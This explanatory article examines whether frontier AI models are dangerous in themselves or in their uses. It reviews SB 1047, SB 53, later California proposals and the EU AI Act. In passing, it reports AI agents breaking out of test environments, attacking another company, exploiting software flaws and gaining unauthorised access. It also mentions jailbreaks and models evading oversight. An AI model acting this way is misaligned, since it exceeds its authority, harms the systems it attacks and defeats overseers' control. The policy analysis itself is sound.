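# Is a powerful AI model dangerous in itself or only in its uses? The dispute over treating frontier models as weapons

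## What it means to say that a model, or its use, is dangerous

General-purpose AI models are programs that follow instructions in ordinary language to write text and software, interpret images, answer technical questions and operate other programs. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. They are dual-use, meaning that the same abilities can serve civilian or military purposes, or helpful or harmful ones. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it.

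People who study or govern frontier models disagree about what makes a model dangerous. On the capability view, a sufficiently capable model is itself a hazard, so rules should apply to the model before anyone uses it. On the application view, a general model is neither safe nor dangerous until someone uses it for something, so rules should apply to uses and users. On the system view, the danger depends on the combination of model, tools, safeguards and access.

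### From weights to harm

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. As Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the developer starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. A shorter round of training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) then turns the model into something like a chatbot. The first stage costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while later adjustments are fairly cheap. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that both stages take, and legislators use it as a rough sign of how capable the model will be.

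Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells remote access, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them.

A model's weights do nothing on their own. To act on the world, a model needs software around it, which Rescorla calls an agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs it and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. A tool may only check a calendar, or it may run any command on the user's computer. Adding tools can therefore give the whole system new abilities without changing the weights.

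Developers then add safeguards: they train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, check account holders and monitor use. Next they deploy the model, which means making it available to their own staff, selected partners or the public. A user then applies it to some purpose, or an agent works unattended, and any harm has to get past both the developer's safeguards and the target's own defences, such as patched software or an email scanner.

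### Where each view puts the danger

The capability view focuses on what a model can do before anyone misuses it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early statement of this view, argued that governments should oversee the most capable models, based on what models could already do and on forecasts of further progress. The reasoning is partly about timing. Rescorla points out that general models do many things nobody specifically trained them to do, and that existing models will probably manage new tasks once someone supplies the technical means and the instructions. If so, a model has the ability to do harm before anyone makes a harmful request. Waiting for that request may also be too late because, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues stress in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), developers cannot recall weights they have published.

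Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, quoted on Willison's blog, states the application view bluntly: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch argued in November 2023 that legislators respond to malware written in C by banning the malware, not by regulating the programming language. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws a similar parallel, noting that past laws applied to browsers and websites rather than to the protocols beneath them. Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz both have a financial interest in how the dispute is resolved.

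The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary. The page behind the link, which the model has no access to, makes it malicious, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

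This argument is strong when a model writes one email, but weaker when an agent picks the victim, writes the message, takes over the account and copies the files. The model then has most of the missing context, although a user can still claim to be running an authorised test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said that defenders would need early warning of such an automated chain. In a May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe objected to the blanket form of the claim. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that choosing among them takes case-by-case judgement.

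The system view starts from that last point. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." They imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that the developer has given no dangerous, non-public biological data. The other is much weaker but contains some of that data. Someone who inspects either model alone may find little to worry about, but the two working together could pose a serious risk.

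Engineers have long thought this way about other machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "downstream" safety, such as whether a self-driving car is safe on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather, with the usual "upstream" questions about frontier models, such as whether a model could evade human control in general. An article in Fortune (2026) argues against one-off certification on the practical ground that nobody can test a model with a tool that does not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors. The drawback of the system view is that inspectors have no single object to inspect.

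### What a law can regulate

Legislators can attach duties to four things: the model, its use, access to it, or the company that develops it.

A law about models has to say which models it covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the order's stated concerns were effects, namely chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, while its threshold measured an input. Officials like compute because they can count it. A compute threshold also tends to exempt small developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes, but new methods may achieve the same ability with less compute. That had already happened by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's account, beat many frontier models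 at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which stronger protection becomes compulsory. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in this, because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

Use-based laws avoid the problem of grading models, but the number of possible uses creates another. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. They argue that, read literally, the bill could have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides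 who sees the advertisement. A use-based law also comes too late for a model that deceives its users, because they cannot detect or fix that property.

Access rules govern who may use a model, for what purposes and at what stage. A government can require identity checks, limit a release to named customers, or forbid publication of the weights. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as separate settings that can change over time, although a company that can close an account on its own servers cannot disable a copy someone has downloaded.

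Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to the developer, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such rules could cover failures that testing a model would not reveal, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages internal systems, or careless use of an unreleased model inside the company. They would do less about a small firm or an individual with a copy of another developer's weights.

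### A formula for added harm

For deliberate misuse, a short formula separates the claims:

**added harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × share of attempts that get past safeguards × damage per success**

The subtraction in brackets is the uplift, the improvement a model gives over the means already available. Professional risk analysts use fuller versions of this formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the frequency of triggering events, times the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, times the resulting harm. It estimates a baseline without AI before adding the model's effect.

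Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, or 2 a year. With the model, 3% would succeed, but safeguards stop 90% of the attempts to use it, and the people they stop fall back on their old methods. The model then adds 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4 successes a year. Without safeguards, the same model would add 200 × 0.02 = 4 successes a year, which is ten times the added harm.

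People who hold the capability view point to the bracketed term, because if a model gives no uplift, the other factors don't matter. Those who hold the application view point to the number of attempts and the damage per success, which policing and better defences can reduce. Supporters of the system view point to the share that gets past safeguards, and to how each factor changes with the others. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so each camp can correctly say that reducing its own factor to zero would eliminate the harm. In practice none of the factors is zero, and halving any of them halves the harm, so the disagreement is about which factor somebody can easily reduce and keep low.

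The factors are also linked. The success rate with the model depends on the attacker's skill, the tools attached and the state of the target's defences, so the weights alone do not determine it. A model may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If 100 such people join the 200 in the example, and there are no safeguards, the added successes rise from 4 to 7.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to quantify such effects for nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked nine security experts to estimate, for one scenario, how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the estimated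 total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The team sensibly warns against basing decisions on the exact figures, since they rest heavily on simulated judgement. The team also criticises current practice on the grounds that a capability score is an "imperfect proxy" for risk, and this criticism does not depend on the exact figures.

Much also depends on what "without the model" means. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools and information. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what the model adds, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. When they applied the method themselves, they found that open-weight models added little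 risk in automated searches for software flaws but a good deal in the making of sexual images of people without consent. The first finding is now dated. By July 2026, Rescorla judged AI models "very effective" at finding and exploiting such flaws, with attackers ahead for the time being. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline. The baseline also rises when each model is compared only with the one before it. If every new release adds one percentage point to the success rate, each looks nearly harmless while the total keeps climbing.

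The formula misses harm that no user attempts. An agent given a legitimate task may break into a computer or delete files while carrying it out, and a formula that starts with the number of attempts then gives zero. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. The formula can cover such harm if its first terms become the number of agent runs times the chance that a run goes beyond its instructions. A million runs a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of doing so (invented figures again), would give ten incidents a year even if no user meant harm. Narayanan and Kapoor confine their essay mainly to misuse and say that its argument applies less strongly to other failures. The application view has least to offer in these cases, since there may be no wrongful use for the law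 to forbid.

### "Weapons-grade"

The strongest versions of the capability view borrow a term from the nuclear industry. Reactors and bombs both depend on uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and enrichment raises its share. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, a typical power reactor uses uranium with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium typically has 90% or more. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets the threshold for high enrichment at 20% in its definition *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*. The level of enrichment matters because a chain reaction needs more material when enrichment is lower, until, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, the mass becomes impractical for a weapon.

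Calling a model "weapons-grade" implies that its ability can be measured on a scale, that models above some threshold on that scale are dangerous, and that the law should treat those models differently. Measuring ability is a harder problem than setting the threshold. Uranium has no perfectly sharp threshold either, since all highly enriched uranium can potentially be used in a bomb, given enough material and expertise. But a uranium sample's enrichment does not depend on who holds it or what equipment is nearby, while the same model weights score higher with better tools or just more computing time per question.

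A model's size also does not determine how dangerous it is. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They define "weaponization" as either the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or an immediate, demonstrated ability to cause it, which combines parts of the application view and the capability view. The legal claim is a proposal rather than a description, and it underlies the plans to control AI the way governments control nuclear material.

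Until 2026 the dispute was mostly about proposed laws. In April of that year Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball asked whether such models are weapons or the next big thing in consumer and business software, and wrote that "the answer is both". By August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, while three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. Officials were now deciding whether particular finished models could be released, and each time they had to choose, openly or not, whether to judge the weights, the safeguards or the likely customers.

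## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which would have placed duties on developers of the largest AI models before anyone could use the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call it the most prominent US proposal to regulate AI at the level of the model. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, and in November 2026 he proposed bringing back several of the duties he had vetoed.

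### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed duties only on developers of a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill* points out that start-ups, small businesses and academics would therefore have had nothing to comply with. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters meant the figure as a rough way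 to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

The legislature's findings warned that people might use future AI to create weapons, but they did not call the models themselves weapons. The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which it defined mostly by scale. The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of similar gravity were also included.

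Under SB 1047, harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This in effect made marginal risk part of the bill, because harm from a model that merely repeated a public textbook would not have counted. The exclusion covered only information, so a developer whose model had carried out an attack itself would have struggled to rely on it, even if every technique in the attack was public.

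Before training a model, the developer had to set up protections against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and a way to shut the model down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later changes such as new tools or missing safeguards, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

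Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. That ban reflects the capability view, since it applied before anyone had misused the model or asked for access. But the bill's scope went beyond the weights themselves. The developer could count its safeguards when judging the risk, and the bill also covered copies of the model combined with other software.

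A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy or derivative that the developer controlled, so it did not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. The bill also required the developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. State officials could not order a shutdown themselves, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

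The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly independent audit. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in compute costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, in addition to any damages.

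### The argument for regulating applications

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI and head of the investment firm AI Fund, made the best-known case against the bill. Writing in TIME after the Assembly vote, he compared a model to an electric motor, whose manufacturer cannot know whether it will go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), written against an earlier draft of the bill, Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak for most purposes. That would stop people from building bombs, but also blenders and dialysis machines. Regulators can instead judge whether a finished blender is safe, and ban some kinds of munitions outright. Ng wanted AI law to regulate applications in the same way, and cited a Senate bill on non-consensual deepfake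 pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews as examples.

The comparison is right about how general the technology is and how little its manufacturer can see, but it is less fair to the bill. Ng objected that no provider can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its product, though the final text required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

The comparison also fits poorly when the technology can itself carry out the harmful task. A motor supplies motion, but whoever builds the bomb must still find the explosive, the guidance system and the target. An AI agent can find the flaw in a company's software, write the code that exploits it and run it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) record in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In such cases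 the model is most of the application, so the motor comparison works better for a chatbot that only drafts text for a person to use.

*Frontier AI Regulation* makes a better comparison, likening agents to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. But this doesn't settle the matter in favour of rules for models, because an inspector assessing the carpenter's abilities would also have to ask about the tools. That approach is closer to the system view.

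Narayanan and Kapoor support the application view more firmly than Ng does because they explain why a model often cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones. In their phishing example, the harmful part is a web page that the model is never shown. AI Snake Oil describes the same problem in biology. Most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Propaganda is even harder to block, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

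This applies only in part to a request for a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The model has information about the flaw, the software and what the code will do, so the code's purpose is clear. The missing context is whether the owner has authorized the user, which matters because a company's own security tester needs the same program as an intruder does.

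What a developer should do then depends on how much legitimate use a refusal would block, a test Narayanan and Kapoor apply in a correction to their essay. They note that a model asked for a sexual image has no information about whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile to refuse all such images, since little is lost, whereas a model that refused all emails would be useless. Exploits fall somewhere between. A blanket refusal would mostly inconvenience security professionals, and a developer can serve them through accounts it has checked. Refusal does more harm as defenders come to depend on models to find flaws before attackers do. A patient attacker can also split the job into pieces that look like ordinary debugging, which makes the requests as hard to tell from legitimate ones as requests for phishing emails.

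For those cases, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on monitoring after the event. An analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account has much more evidence than a model that judges them one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. Because this rule regulates access, it doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model themselves.

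### The argument for regulating models

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues granted much of the premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay eight months before it appeared. They wrote that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while building the model. Copywriting, for instance, is helpful in a company's internal messages but harmful in a propaganda campaign.

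They drew the opposite conclusion. If nobody can foresee who will use a model, they argued, rules for easily identified users such as hospitals and power companies will miss the users who matter most, criminals and hostile governments, who do not obey regulators anyway. They therefore wanted duties to apply throughout a model's life, from development onwards, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards fail, and models spread.

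Anderljung and colleagues report that models' overall performance improves smoothly with more computing and data, but that particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. They have stronger evidence that people discover new behavior in models after release. Users found that a model solved more problems if they told it to reason step by step, and one user discovered, years after GPT-3 came out, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

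This evidence supports testing but also counts against relying on a single test before release. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem with yearly reassessments and tests for later modifications.

The two sides agree on the facts about safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues describe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. Ng cites jailbreaks too, and adds that nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning the safety training out of an open-weight model. Ng sees this as a reason not to hold developers responsible, since they cannot prevent misuse. Anderljung and colleagues think it makes the decision to release more important, because a developer has less control afterwards.

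Which inference is better depends on the size of the harm. Society can tolerate some bad blenders and punish the people who misuse them, but it cannot sensibly wait for a mass-casualty attack and then sue. SB 1047 was limited to critical harm, so it mostly dealt with cases where Ng's argument is weakest.

There is limited evidence on how models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 to fine-tune LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. Neither model posed the kind of danger the bill was meant to prevent, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that their cases are not necessarily typical. The LLaMA leak does show that restricting access may do little once enough people have the weights.

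Anderljung and colleagues also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. They wanted to cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, since many precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a model has them. Legislators need a test that a company can apply in advance. SB 1047 used compute and cost, and Newsom criticized the bill for that choice.

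### Newsom's two objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

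These objections have different implications for what the law should cover. If size is a poor guide to danger, the law should cover a small model trained on pathogen data in a private laboratory. If what matters is the setting in which a model is used, the law should exempt even a very large model that summarises meeting notes. A supporter of the capability view could raise the objection about size, since it assumes that models can be dangerous and faults the bill for missing some of them. The objection about setting belongs to the application view.

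Newsom reconciled them by framing the debate as a choice between thresholds based on cost and computation and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". This is the system view, and it is hard to fault as a principle. As a legal test, however, it leads to roughly what SB 1047 would have required. The developer of a general model does not know on the day of release all the settings in which it will be used, so somebody has to test what the model can do and guess at the rest.

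Taken separately, the objection about size is the better one. The $100 million floor would have permanently excluded cheaper models, however capable they became, and o1-mini, a small but capable model, came out that same month. Still, Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left narrow models out. They mention a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to look for poisons. They thought targeted laws suited such systems better, partly because it is easier to prove what the builder of a narrow, dangerous model intended. This kind of gap is a weak reason to reject the bill, since a second law could fill it.

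The objection about setting is weaker for critical harms, because someone planning a biological attack does not work in a regulated environment, such as a bank or a hospital, that legislators could list in advance. The bill also put the duties on the developer, not on a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails. Those duties might well have led to higher prices and later releases for the developer's customers.

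Newsom also objected that the state did not yet know enough about AI, and this complaint turned out to matter more than the other two. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

### SB 53 and the turn to the developer

The veto led to a working group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed it. Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025, to take effect in January 2026. Lawfare describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI.

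SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists what the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and risks from the developer's internal use of a model, such as the model getting around oversight. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

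SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped the duties that applied before training and the mandatory shutdown capability, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the law.

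SB 53 still starts with the model, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training one with more than 10^26 operations. But the heavier duties apply only if the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, which is a fact about the company rather than the model. Once a company meets both tests, the law can regulate its conduct as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had foreseen such a hybrid, in which a property of a model triggers the law but the duties concern the whole company. They justify focusing on the company partly by comparison with other industries. US regulators approve drugs one product at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because one failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan see frontier AI as more like banking, because developers keep changing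 their models and a fault in one can spread to others, for example when a developer uses a flawed model to train or monitor its successors. They add that legislators can keep track of five or ten large companies more easily than changes in training methods.

Their sample law, however, used spending on AI research and development, which is a better measure for this purpose than revenue. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a dangerous model while staying below SB 53's revenue threshold, and so escape the framework duty when it had the least experience. But accountants already measure revenue, and a revenue threshold spares companies that could not afford the paperwork.

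SB 53 leaves two of the veto message's objections to SB 1047 unresolved. It does nothing about small, specialised models from small companies, and its duties do not depend on where anyone deploys a model. Newsom still signed SB 53, which demands less of developers. SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mainly requires them to explain how they manage risk, which addresses his complaint about the lack of evidence.

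Singer and colleagues say SB 53 is meant to make companies produce evidence while officials check their claims, because governments that act early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave the public exposed. A year after the law passed, the Carnegie team found that basic questions about implementation were still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The team's firsthand knowledge of the subject is a strength, but its members' affiliations are a reason for some caution. One of the writers now works for Anthropic, another for the state's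 emergency services office, and Ball, who advised the team, for OpenAI.

### Other states and Congress

SB 53 has become a template for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 set up similar frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They therefore regulate developers rather than focusing mainly on a particular use of frontier models.

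Critics on the capability side think this leaves out the most important requirement, that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risk. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no existing law or proposal requires this, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but it is right about SB 53, under which a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it faithfully. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its practices with those of similar developers.

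Federal proposals have multiplied, but none has become a statute. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework appeared in the same week of June as a White House executive order and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation also counted blueprints from Anthropic and Google. Some companies that offered Congress their own drafts had opposed a proposed state law in 2024.

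### Newsom's proposals of November 2026

California acted again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors of AI systems. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit may reduce their liability. Nine days later Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts, including *Frontier AI Regulation* co-author Gillian Hadfield, how to strengthen the state's safety laws.

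He published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets them out. They go beyond SB 1047 in some respects, as the table shows.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer, subject to a legal duty of reasonable care | The developer | The state |
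| Duties during training | Yes, starting before training | No compulsory protocol before training | Independent testing at all stages |
| Power to block a release | Ban if an unreasonable risk remains | None | Enforceable standards and emergency shutdown |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No requirement | Developer must be able to carry one out, and the state may order one |
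| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | No compulsory audit | Compulsory independent verification |
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Not yet law |

The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would do this by limiting how much computing power a company can devote to AI systems that do AI research. Such a rule partly fits both the capability view and the application view. It restricts a particular use of a model, as Ng would want, but the user is the developer, and the harm lies in what the next model may be able to do.

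Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the advocacy and careers group 80,000 Hours and strongly supports the plan, expects the legislature to consider it after returning on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon and considers a court challenge the greater risk. The state's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks on the AI company Hugging Face, so a court may have to consider a developer's responsibility for its models before the legislature has defined it.

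## The European Union's AI Act: rules for uses and rules for models

In July 2024, a month before California's legislature passed SB 1047, the European Union published its AI Act, which regulates both uses and models. The Act bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others, as supporters of the application view would want. Reflecting the capability view, it also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models. Negotiators agreed on the model rules late in the talks, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep them out of the Act.

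### How a law about uses came to cover models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021. Its draft sorted AI by use and placed heavier duties on uses that could do more harm. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none.

This approach depends on the concept of "intended purpose", which is still in the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines it as the use that the provider has in mind for a system, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. (The provider is usually the company that develops a system or model and offers it under its own name.) The purpose is easy to state for software that reads X-rays, but the provider of a general language model cannot do the same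 because its customers choose the purposes. After ChatGPT made such models popular in late 2022, legislators had to decide whether to regulate them directly or leave every duty to the companies that build products on them.

By autumn 2023 negotiators favoured tiered duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against such binding rules on 18 November. According to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, the three governments wrote that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. The Paypers' *France, Germany, and Italy agree on AI regulation*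 explains that developers would also have to write model cards, which give basic information about a model.

The governments argued on legal grounds that general rules for foundation models would contradict an Act meant to be risk-based and technology-neutral, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. That is a fair reading of the 2021 draft, but it doesn't show that the draft was right to regulate only uses. The governments also had companies to protect. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company.

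The three governments accepted part of the case for regulating developers when they proposed model cards. A bank that builds a loan-assessment tool on another company's model is responsible for the tool, but it did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it. Rules for uses therefore work only if the developer hands over information. The remaining dispute was over how firmly the law should compel developers to do so, and whether it should require anything more of them.

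The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, but only developers of the most capable models would have safety duties. The duties became binding, and the codes remained as an optional way for developers to show compliance. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the code published in July 2025.

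### Forbidden and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the Act forbids certain practices, including AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, social scoring, building facial-recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately online, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, raised the number of forbidden practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not deal with AI as a weapon in the literal sense.

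Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use under certain conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

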